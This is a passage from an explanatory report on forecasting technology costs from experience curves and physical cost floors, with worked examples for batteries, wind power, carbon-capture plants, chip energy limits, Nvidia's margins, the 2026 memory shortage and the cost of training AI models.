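| 0 | $70.00 | $30.00 | $100.00 | 30% |
| 3 | $24.01 | $25.72 | $49.73 | 52% |
| 10 | $1.98 | $17.96 | $19.94 | 90% |

A forecaster who looked only at the total cost would measure a learning rate of 25 percent over the past three doublings. Extending that rate gives $41.83 after three more doublings, which is 16 percent too low, and $5.47 after ten, which is too low by a factor of 3.6. By then the slow part makes up nearly all of the cost, and the total falls by only 8 percent per doubling. If the two learning rates stay constant, a forecast made this way is always too low.

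*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes the same effect in Böhm and co-authors' forecast for electrolysers, whose overall learning rate declined as capacity grew. It also notes that the approach requires detailed knowledge of each part's cost and learning rate, and still lets the total cost fall without limit.

If each part of a technology kept its own constant rate of cost change, the cost curves of most technologies would flatten with experience. Way and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this in more than 100 technologies, which is a good objection to forecasts that assume constant rates. One possible reason is that engineers turn to whichever part has become the largest expense, so a part whose cost has been falling slowly may start to get cheaper faster.

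A forecaster who splits a product into parts must also choose a starting total, x₀, for each one. *The structure of technological learning* gives the example of an electrolyser's stack, the core where water is split. PEM stacks, a newer type, cost about $600 per kilowatt, and halving that at a 20 percent learning rate takes 3.1 doublings. If PEM makers learn only from the roughly 1 gigawatt of PEM stacks built so far, buyers have to spend about $3 billion to halve the cost. If PEM shares one learning curve with the older alkaline type, the starting total is about 24 gigawatts, and the same halving takes about $60 billion. Here x₀ changes the forecast far more than a small floor would.

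### Battery cells, material by material

The most detailed combined forecast is *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*, by Yao, Benson and Chueh. It adds up the materials in a battery cell and then the cost of making it:

cell price = Σ quantity(t) · [floor(t) + (price₀ − floor₀) · (x/x₀)^(−b)] + manufacturing₀ · (y/y₀)^(−c)

The sum runs over the cathode and anode materials, the electrolyte, the separator, the metal foils and a few others. Each has its own floor, starting total and learning rate. The quantity of each main material per kWh also falls over time:

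quantity(t) = minimum + A · exp(−kt)

The minimum for the electrodes depends on the most charge a gram of the material could hold in theory, and the minimum for the foils depends on how thin a maker can practically roll them. Yao and co-authors set no floor for manufacturing because they found no clear physical basis for one.

They avoided the statistical problem by calculating each material's floor from the minerals it contains and their market prices. They then subtracted the floor from the material's past prices and fitted a learning curve to the rest, so they had to estimate only the learning rate from the price history.

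Every fitted learning rate was lower than the 21 percent that earlier studies had found for whole cells. The cost of a whole cell could fall faster than the price of any of its components because materials became modestly cheaper per kilogram while each kWh also needed fewer kilograms.

For LFP cells, the model gives $51 per kWh in 2030 if lithium carbonate costs just under $22,000 a tonne, and $45 if it costs about $10,500. Lithium recently traded at about $11,400, so $45 is the fairer figure to test. LFP cells averaged $58 in 2026, or about $53 in the study's 2023 dollars. Prices would have to fall another 16 percent to reach $45 by 2030, which looks plausible. The model also reproduces past cell prices well, but its learning rates were fitted to those years, so this is weaker evidence.

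The study mainly aimed to estimate when sodium-ion cells might become cheaper than LFP cells, and it compared the two in 6,048 scenarios. It defines a "price advantage" as at least an 80 percent chance that sodium is cheaper. In 2,522 scenarios, or 42 percent, sodium has no such advantage before 2050. That figure is a share of scenarios, not a probability, because nobody knows how likely each scenario is. The study also favours sodium by assuming that its makers can use lithium-ion factories and achieve high yields from the start, and that lithium-ion gets no next-generation materials.

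If lithium stays near $10,000 a tonne, sodium has a price advantage in almost no scenario without a disruption to the supply of graphite, which LFP cells also need. If lithium is at about $50,000, more than 55 percent of the sodium designs gain a price advantage before 2035. Storing more energy in each cell also has a large effect, but faster learning has only a modest one.

Sodium cells with a tin anode start about 30 percent cheaper than those with the usual hard carbon, but their price then falls more slowly because the cost of the tin sets a floor. Tin is an expensive metal and the design already uses it efficiently, so neither its price nor the amount used can fall much.

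### Wind power and a floor found in the data

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind electricity into parts, using about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries:

cost per MWh = (equipment + installation) · (R + γ) / Y

Equipment means the solar modules or wind turbines. Installation covers everything else in the investment, including foundations, cables, permits and labour. R is the yearly payment to investors and γ is yearly maintenance, both as shares of the investment. Y is the electricity produced each year per unit of capacity. They found no reliable long-term trend in R or Y, so the forecast depends on the first bracket.

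Since 1990, solar modules and solar installation have both become about 12 percent cheaper each year. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, and wind installation has not become cheaper. If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2050, in 2020 dollars. Wind electricity will cost about $43 per MWh that year and later level off at about $35.

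The $35 per MWh covers installation alone. In the model, the cost of installation levels off at roughly $450 per kilowatt, which is 31 percent of the $1,440 per kilowatt that the average wind farm cost to build across countries in 2022. The average cost of wind electricity across countries that year was $112 per MWh, and 31 percent of that is $35.

Unlike the solar floors that Way and colleagues criticised, the wind floor is based on decades of data, which show that installation hasn't become cheaper. But it extrapolates a flat trend and, like the solar floors, isn't a physical limit, so it would fail if builders learned to install turbines more cheaply. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines have been harder to install, which cancelled out the savings from experience. If so, installation could become cheaper once turbines stop growing.

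The $35 also can't be compared directly with other published costs. IRENA's average for new onshore wind farms in 2024 was already slightly lower, at $34 per MWh. But that average gives more weight to countries that build a lot, and it relies largely on developers' forecasts of electricity output, which tend to be too high.

To check whether forecasting each part of a cost separately is more accurate, Baumgärtner and Farmer simulated 5,000 pairs of cost series and forecast each pair 15 years ahead. When both series fell at the same rate, forecasting their total worked about as well, and slightly better with few years of data. When one series fell by 10 percent a year and the other stayed flat, separate forecasts were clearly better. The simulation assumes that the flat series stays flat, so it is evidence for the method but not for the wind floor. In a test on real costs, the difference between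 the two methods was not statistically significant because there were too few data.

Baumgärtner's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), also concludes that wind may soon reach its floor cost. The thesis contains an earlier version of the same study, so it isn't independent support.

### Starting from the cost of a first plant

A technology that nobody has built at full size has no price history. For such cases, *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies* (Rubin, Berghout and colleagues, 2021) recommends a hybrid method. The forecaster makes a bottom-up estimate of the first commercial plant's cost and then applies an experience curve to each section of the plant.

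A bottom-up estimate of a mature plant can answer the "what if" question of what electricity would cost if the plant met all its goals. It can't answer the "what will" question of what the plant will actually cost, because nobody has the experience of building the earlier plants. "What if" studies often assume that a plant runs at 85 percent of capacity or more, while American coal plants averaged between 48 and 67 percent in the 2010s.

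The estimate for a first plant should include both the spare equipment that cautious engineers add and allowances for unforeseen costs. If a process has been tested only in a small pilot plant, the guidelines call for adding 20 to 35 percent to its cost, and up to another 20 percent for problems connecting new parts for the first time.

A hypothetical power plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt, and its new carbon capture unit is estimated to add $1,000. Allowances of 30 and 10 percent raise the unit's cost to $1,400 and the total to $3,400. Sulphur scrubbers, an older kind of pollution control, had a learning rate of 11 percent. The next table uses that rate to forecast the cost of the sixteenth plant, four doublings after the first.

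| Assumption | Capture unit | Rest of plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the capture unit learns | $878 | $2,000 | $2,878 |
| The unit learns only after the fourth plant | $1,109 | $2,000 | $3,109 |
| The whole plant learns | $878 | $1,255 | $2,133 |

The cost of the rest of the plant hardly falls, because the world has already built thousands like it and 15 more are a tiny fraction of a doubling. That cost acts as a floor over this range, although no physical limit is involved. The second row reflects a warning from Rubin and colleagues that builders may need to build several plants before they achieve even the cost estimated for the first.

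Choosing the learning rate is harder than the example suggests. The same paper lists rates for onshore wind of 5.9 percent from 1982 to 2016 and 24.5 percent from 2009 to 2016. Over four doublings, the cost falls by 22 percent at the first rate and 68 percent at the second.

The method also depends on the estimate for the first plant, and the suggested allowances may be too small for the most difficult projects. Even allowances of 35 plus 20 percent raise an estimate by only about half, while American nuclear estimates were too low by a factor of about three. Fusion power is harder still because no commercial plant exists. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds experience curves for parts such as magnets and lasers, but the starting costs are also estimates.

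### Extending the curve to very large production

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, has argued that if experience curves are extended over very large future production, costs keep falling until they reach physical limits. The combined formula shows why this could be true, because with any positive learning rate, the part of the cost above F shrinks towards zero as production grows. The long-run cost therefore depends only on the floor, F.

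The learning rate determines how long that run is. The water pump from the first section costs $70 to make and has a materials floor of $4.70, and 10,000 have been made so far. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the part of the cost above the floor shrinks to the size of the floor after about 12 doublings, or 35 million pumps. With a learning rate of 5 percent, it takes 51 doublings, or about 28 billion billion pumps, which is far more than could ever be sold.

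Shulman's argument therefore depends on production continuing to grow. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow. With plausible slower growth, Wright's law gives a solar cost of $12 to $15 per MWh in 2050 instead of $8. Unless designs come to use less material, each doubling of cumulative production also takes about as much material as all earlier production combined, so material scarcity could raise the cost floor.

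The learning rate must also hold over more doublings than anyone has observed. According to Baumgärtner, solar electricity generation has grown by five orders of magnitude since 1990, which is about 17 doublings. A billionfold increase in production would take 30 doublings.

Finally, production itself has to lower the cost, and the backtests couldn't show that it does. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the Second World War as a natural experiment, since armies ordered more weapons because of the war and not because weapons had become cheaper. As Baumgärtner and Farmer summarise it, higher demand did lower costs, but a simple time trend predicted them about as well. If much of the fall in cost comes from research or the passage of time, a sudden thousandfold increase in production would lower costs far less than Wright's law implies.

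Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, applies similar reasoning to robots that build more robots. It assumes that the cost of a robot halves with every one to five doublings of the number of robots. Over 30 doublings, the cost falls a billionfold at the fast end of that range and 64-fold at the slow end. Forethought extends the curves to the number of robots the Earth could support and gets a robot population that doubles in less than a day. It then sets a more cautious limit of days or weeks on the doubling time, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

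Over so many doublings, only a cost floor that doesn't depend on the design is sure to hold. For the pump, that floor is the cost of the energy needed to lift the water, not the $4.70 cost of materials.

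## Computer chips: predicted physical limits and the price of computing

Physical law sets a floor on the energy computing needs, but today's chips use so much more that the floor hardly affects a forecast. Engineers have predicted many nearer limits for chips. Most of those predictions failed, though one limit did change the trend.

A chip consists of transistors, which are tiny switches, and the wires between them. A voltage on a part called the gate turns the current through a transistor on or off. Smaller transistors use less energy, and more of them fit on each silicon wafer.

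### Limits that engineers got round

Chipmakers print circuits with light. Around 1980, many engineers expected this method to fail for features smaller than about 1 micrometre, because light can't easily print lines much finer than its wavelength. Chipmakers switched to shorter wavelengths and better lenses, and later put water between the lens and the wafer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light and etch features smaller than a virus, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

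In 1999 researchers at Bell Labs calculated that the silicon dioxide layer under a transistor's gate would not work if it were thinner than about 0.7 nanometres, because current would leak straight through it. The industry was on course to need layers that thin by about 2012. Intel avoided the limit in 2007 by using a hafnium compound that does the same job in a thicker layer.

Transistors also leak current when they are switched off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that this leakage grew from 0.01 percent of the power used for switching to about 10 percent as features shrank from 1 to 0.1 micrometres. In the early 2000s the industry's official roadmap projected that leakage would dominate by the end of the decade. But a 2014 study found that leakage made up less than 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

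In the 2010s chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current far more completely than older transistors did. Leakage would waste 520 watts in a chip with 80 billion of the older transistors, but about 0.01 watts in a chip with the same number of FinFETs.

All three limits were design-specific floors, as was Frank's 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could perform at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 49 billion even without its specialised matrix units. Frank's figure may have been right for the transistors of 2005, but he gave no uncertainty range, so Ho and colleagues think it is hard to tell whether later chips contradict it.

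### The voltage limit

For decades, chipmakers lowered the supply voltage as they shrank transistors. The energy to charge a wire or gate is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Halving every dimension and the voltage therefore cuts the energy of each switch to an eighth, so a chip of the same area can run four times as many transistors twice as fast without giving off more heat.

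Lowering the supply voltage to save energy largely stopped working around 2005. At room temperature, the current through even an ideal transistor of the usual type falls only tenfold for each 60 millivolts that its gate voltage drops below the switching point. Lowering the switching point by 60 millivolts, so that the chip can run on less voltage, therefore makes the transistor leak ten times as much when off. Supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 volts by 2005, which cut the energy per switch 17-fold. It has since fallen only to about 0.7 volts, which cut the energy per switch by a further factor of 3.

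If a chip's dimensions are halved at a fixed voltage and its speed still doubles, it gives off four times as much heat per unit of area. To avoid this heat, makers stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's fastest processors went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a rise of 44 percent a year. Extending that trend to 2023 gives more than 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6. An H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz and gets its performance from doing many calculations at once.

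Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. The number of calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. A forecaster in 2000 who extended the old rate to 2023 would have predicted a 41,000-fold gain. At the newer rate the gain was about 370-fold, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 110. This error is about as large as the one from extrapolating the DNA sequencing trend in 2006, but in the opposite direction.

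### How much energy a calculation needs

The lowest floor comes from Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit forces something that could be in either of two states into one of them, and this must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a 16-bit operation erases 16 bits, it needs at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

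Ho and colleagues estimate a more practical limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all current processors. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q · N + c · L · N · V²

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor. N is the number of transistors switched per operation, and it also stands in for the number of wires charged. Each wire has length L and capacitance c per metre, and V is the supply voltage. The operations are 4-bit, the least precise that AI developers use.

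| Quantity | Range at the limit | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistors switched, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, c | 20 to 200 pF/m | 63 pF/m |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

At the middle values, which are geometric means, switching takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires take 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because in most combinations one of the two terms is much larger than the other and accounts for most of the total.

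Wires in today's chips have a capacitance of about 200 picofarads per metre and a length of about 240 nanometres per transistor. Reaching the middle values would cut the energy per wire by a factor of about 130, combining factors of about 8 from lower voltage, 5 from shorter wires and 3 from lower capacitance. None of these reductions is certain. The capacitance has hardly changed since 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, which would cut the energy by only 27 percent. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would be only four times its current when off, too small a difference for a reliable chip.

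The next table converts the limit to 16-bit operations, assuming, as Ho and colleagues do, that each takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit operation. The B200 is an Nvidia chip from 2024.

| | Joules per operation | Operations per joule | Room left above the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹² | |
| B200 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.25 × 10¹² | |
| Estimated CMOS limit | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130-fold |
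| Landauer's bound | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 10-million-fold |

The CMOS limit is uncertain by a factor of about 5 either way, so the remaining room for improvement could easily be 26-fold or 650-fold. That room also depends on the precision of the operations. In practice, halving the number of bits only about doubles a chip's speed, so a B200 does roughly four times as many 4-bit operations per joule as 16-bit ones. Measured in 4-bit operations, the B200 is about 520-fold below the limit.

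How soon chips reach the limit depends on how fast their energy efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The institute's newer overview repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29 percent a year. The gain from Nvidia's A100 in 2020 to the B200, about threefold in four years, falls between the two rates. A 130-fold gain after 2024 would take until about 2039 at the faster rate and 2043 at the slower one.

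The CMOS limit is also a floor for only one kind of design, in which a chip turns the energy stored in its transistors and wires into heat at every switch. "Reversible" designs would recover some of that energy. The limit also leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules for one 16-bit operation and about 80 picojoules for reading a 16-bit number from memory. Chips avoid much of this energy use by using each number many times once they have fetched it. Still, a processor at the limit would be much less efficient than estimated if its memory did not improve as well.

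### A network that pays only for its memory

Even Landauer's bound applies only to computers that erase bits. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers, multiplying them by stored weights called parameters. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, asks how little energy such a network would need if it were a physical object whose parts settle into the answer. In this model, something like springs connects each layer to the next, and each input has exactly one arrangement in which no spring is stretched.

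This arrangement has the same free energy (energy available to do work) whatever the input or the weights, so moving slowly from one input to another takes no net energy. Moving at the highest useful speed takes roughly k · T for each number in the widest layer, however many multiplications the springs perform, whereas a digital chip uses energy for every multiplication.

Learning, by contrast, requires changing the parameters, which takes a few k · T of energy per parameter however slowly it happens. Tkachenko therefore concludes that a neural network's thermodynamic energy requirement comes from its memory, not its arithmetic. At one k · T each, writing 671 billion parameters would take only 3 billionths of a joule.

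For a network with 65 billion parameters, Tkachenko gives these rough figures for producing one token, a word or part of a word:

| | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| Current hardware | 1 |
| Digital chip at Landauer's bound | 10⁻⁸ |
| Ideal physical network at full speed | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ideal physical network, run very slowly | 0 |

The theory held up in a simulation of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The work required came within 4 percent of the predicted minimum, and accuracy dropped to chance when the network used too little energy to overcome thermal noise. But the model leaves out some parts of modern language models, including attention, which relates the words in a text to one another. It covers writing the parameters but not keeping them stored, and it leaves out the control and measurement equipment that uses most of the energy in real devices of this kind. The theory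 is of little use for forecasting cost, but it shows that a change of design could in principle go below a bound that many people treat as absolute.

### Performance per dollar

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, much smaller than the price of the chip. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

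Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Performance here is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so extra speed that comes only from using less precise numbers doesn't count as a gain. At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar would grow 54-fold in ten years, and the ends of the range give 22-fold and 159-fold.

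Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. Extrapolating the first rate for five years gives a 1.3-fold gain, while extrapolating the second gives a 32-fold gain. Growth has been steadier over the longer period since the early 2010s, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year.

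Nearly all of the gain came from new chip models. The H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but performs about 200 times as well.

AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and each halving of the bits roughly doubled a chip's speed. There is little or no room to go lower, so a trend in plain operations per dollar, which includes these gains, will probably overestimate future progress.

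### What an AI chip costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a bottom-up estimate of the production cost of a current AI chip. A B200 has two large pieces of silicon called logic dies, which do the calculations, and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the dies with data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the dies and joins them to the memory in a step called packaging.

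| Component | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Two dies from a $17,000 wafer | $900 |
| Memory | 192 GB at about $15 per GB | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Share of TSMC's packaging revenue | $1,100 |
| Failed packages | Dies and memory lost | $1,000 |
| Power parts, board, assembly and testing | | $500 |
| Total | | $6,400 |

About 62 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a round wafer 300 millimetres across, so each die costs $274. If 60 percent of them work, a working die costs $457 and a pair costs $914.

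Failed packages are expensive because nobody can recover the parts inside. Epoch AI assumes that between 65 and 95 percent of packages work, which puts the loss at $420 to $1,700 per good chip. Better packaging could therefore save more than getting the logic dies for free.

A materials floor is almost useless for chips because almost all of the manufacturing cost comes from turning cheap materials into very precise structures. The silicon in the two dies weighs about 3 grams and would cost less than 10 cents even at $30 a kilogram. If the copper, gold and other materials in the chip cost $50, which is a guess, the chip's price would be about 700 times its materials cost, or 14 times the ratio Musk calculated for rockets.

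### How much of the price is margin

Nvidia's B200 chips sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the price is 5.5 times the estimated manufacturing cost, for a gross margin of 82 percent. The cost estimate excludes research, software and sales, and Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems that probably have lower margins.

In November 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October.

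| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | Billions | Per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 | $100.00 |
| Cost of the products sold | $29.2 | $25.20 |
| Operating expenses, including research | $9.2 | $7.90 |
| Operating income | $77.5 | $66.90 |
| Net income, after tax and other items | $65.3 | $56.40 |

If Nvidia had charged only enough to cover its costs and expenses, its customers would have paid about a third as much. A threefold price cut equals 2.8 years of progress at 49 percent a year. No company sells without a profit for long, but with an operating margin of 10 percent, its prices would still have been 63 percent lower. Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' profits, so the margin across the whole supply chain is larger still.

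Margins also distort comparisons between chips. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while the GB200, which is based on the B200, delivers 1.8 times as much. But Google designs its own chips and pays only the cost of production plus its partners' margins. If the GB200 were priced at its manufacturing cost, it would deliver nearly 10 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its market price.

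The next table compares these prices with the energy limits. It shows the cost of 10²¹ 16-bit operations on a B200, assuming the chip runs at full speed for five years and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Item | Cost per 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|
| Chip at its selling price, $35,000 | $99 |
| Chip at its manufacturing cost, $6,400 | $18 |
| Electricity today | $12 |
| Electricity at the CMOS limit | $0.10 |
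| Electricity at Landauer's bound | $0.0000013 |

Real chips run well below full speed, so actual costs are higher. At today's prices, free electricity would save only 11 percent. But electricity already costs two-thirds as much as making the chip, so it would seriously limit further price cuts if margins shrank and manufacturing kept getting cheaper.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while the share of logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent. New chips carry far more memory. The B300, the newest Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100.

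The bottleneck in chip production also moved, from advanced packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used 98 or 99 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to about 84 percent by the end of 2025. They bought around 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2024. They used only about a tenth of TSMC's capacity for advanced logic chips.

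The shortage then reached ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, which the same companies make. Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that the shortage affected nearly every type of memory by June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent, so the average price had risen 4.5-fold.

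Memory became 4.5 times as expensive over those twelve months, so a forecast that extended its earlier price decline of 36 percent a year would have been too low by a factor of 7. A floor based on the cost of materials would not have helped, since the cost of the silicon in a memory chip did not rise by that much. The price rose because buyers were competing for a nearly fixed supply.

Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 uses memory prices from before this surge. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* reports a 2027 forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) for HBM4, the next generation of memory. At those prices, a chip with a B200's memory and packaging losses would cost $8,600 to $13,400 to make. If it still sold for $35,000, the gross margin would fall from 82 percent to between 62 and 75 percent. So far, Nvidia's gross margin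 has risen, from 73.4 percent a year earlier to 74.8 percent in the latest quarter, so the company must have had favourable contracts or passed the cost on to buyers.

The effect on buyers could be large. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total capital spending grows by half. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar ends in 2025, so it doesn't yet cover this period.

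Forecasters expect DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects a rise of 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent. Supply may be tighter than these forecasts suggest, because industry sources told Han (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026) that they expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters.

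### Renting a chip

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour to train or run models. The following estimate shows what an owner has to charge to break even. It assumes a $35,000 chip, another $25,000 for its share of the server, network and building, and an interest rate of 10 percent. It also assumes that the chip lasts five years, that customers rent it 80 percent of the time, and that it draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server.

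| Case | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Base case | $2.45 |
| Chip lasts four years | $2.89 |
| Nvidia sells the chip without profit, for about $11,600 | $1.57 |

The four-year case is realistic for the most demanding work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If Nvidia passed on the full increase in memory costs without adding margin, the base-case rent would rise by 8 to 26 cents an hour.

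Market rents can differ widely from these figures. As with solar factories, a glut could push rents far below break-even, towards the cost of electricity (15 cents an hour), staff and maintenance. In a shortage like that of 2026, the high price of new servers lets owners of older chips charge more, even though those chips cost no more to run.

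## The cost of training AI models

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts text well, which can take thousands of chips several months. People use "training cost" to mean either the cost of the largest training run or the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. The largest run costs more every year because developers choose to run bigger ones, while a fixed level of performance costs less because each dollar buys more computation and newer methods need less of it.

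### Rising and falling costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, reaching about $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Extending the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 to that date gives $305 million, which is too low by a factor of 1.6.

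Leading developers rarely publish what their training runs cost. If spending has kept growing 2.4-fold a year since Grok 4, the largest run now costs about $1.7 billion.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that better training techniques and data cut the development cost of reaching a fixed level of performance by a factor of three each year. Chip performance per dollar has also recently risen by 49 percent a year. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of 4.5 each year. The next table applies both to a training run that costs $100 million today.

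| Years from now | Largest run | Run that matches today's performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $240 million | $22 million |
| 2 | $576 million | $5.0 million |
| 3 | $1,382 million | $1.1 million |

The middle column is in effect a forecast of budgets. Neither a physical cost floor nor a learning rate applies to it, because budgets stop rising when companies or governments can't or won't spend more. Epoch AI estimates that a national project with spending comparable to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme could train a model using 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4.

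### The bill for one model

The cost of developing a model has four parts:

cost = N / (P · U) + staff + data + experiments

N is the number of operations in the final training run. P is the number of operations a dollar would buy if the chips ran at full speed, and U is utilisation, the share of full speed the chips reach.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is well behind today's leading models, but its developer published most of the figures needed. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total number of operations, N, is therefore about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴.

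DeepSeek's training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.66 million of those hours. Dividing N by that time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is 35 percent of its maximum speed for 16-bit numbers. At the rent DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour, pretraining cost $5.3 million and the whole run cost $5.6 million.

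The next table calculates that rent from an owner's costs, assuming that the chips last five years and are in use 80 percent of the time, with interest at 10 percent. The staff and experiment figures are rough guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $30,000 each | $3.1 million |
| Other hardware | $20,000 per chip for servers, network and building | $2.1 million |
| Energy | 1.3 kilowatts per chip at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.4 million |
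| Final run | | $5.6 million |
| People | 150 staff for a year at $150,000 | $22.5 million |
| Experiments | Four times the computation of the final run | $22.4 million |
| Total, without data | | $50.5 million |

Chips make up 56 percent of the cost of the final run, and energy only 6 percent. But the final run is only a ninth of the total cost, and DeepSeek says its published figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The guess about the cost of experiments could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the order of magnitude is reasonable. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Cottier and co-authors put staff at 29 to 49 percent of development cost for the models they studied, and the share in this estimate is 45 percent.

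The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, have also taken up a larger share of spending since 2024. DeepSeek used just 5,000 chip-hours for them, but developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding this stage at the same rate for only another year or two.

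### A floor for the same run

The electricity for DeepSeek's run cost about $362,000 on the assumptions above. If an H800 costs $3,500 to manufacture, the run used up another $278,000 worth of chips. Together these come to $640,000, or 11 percent of the cost DeepSeek reported.

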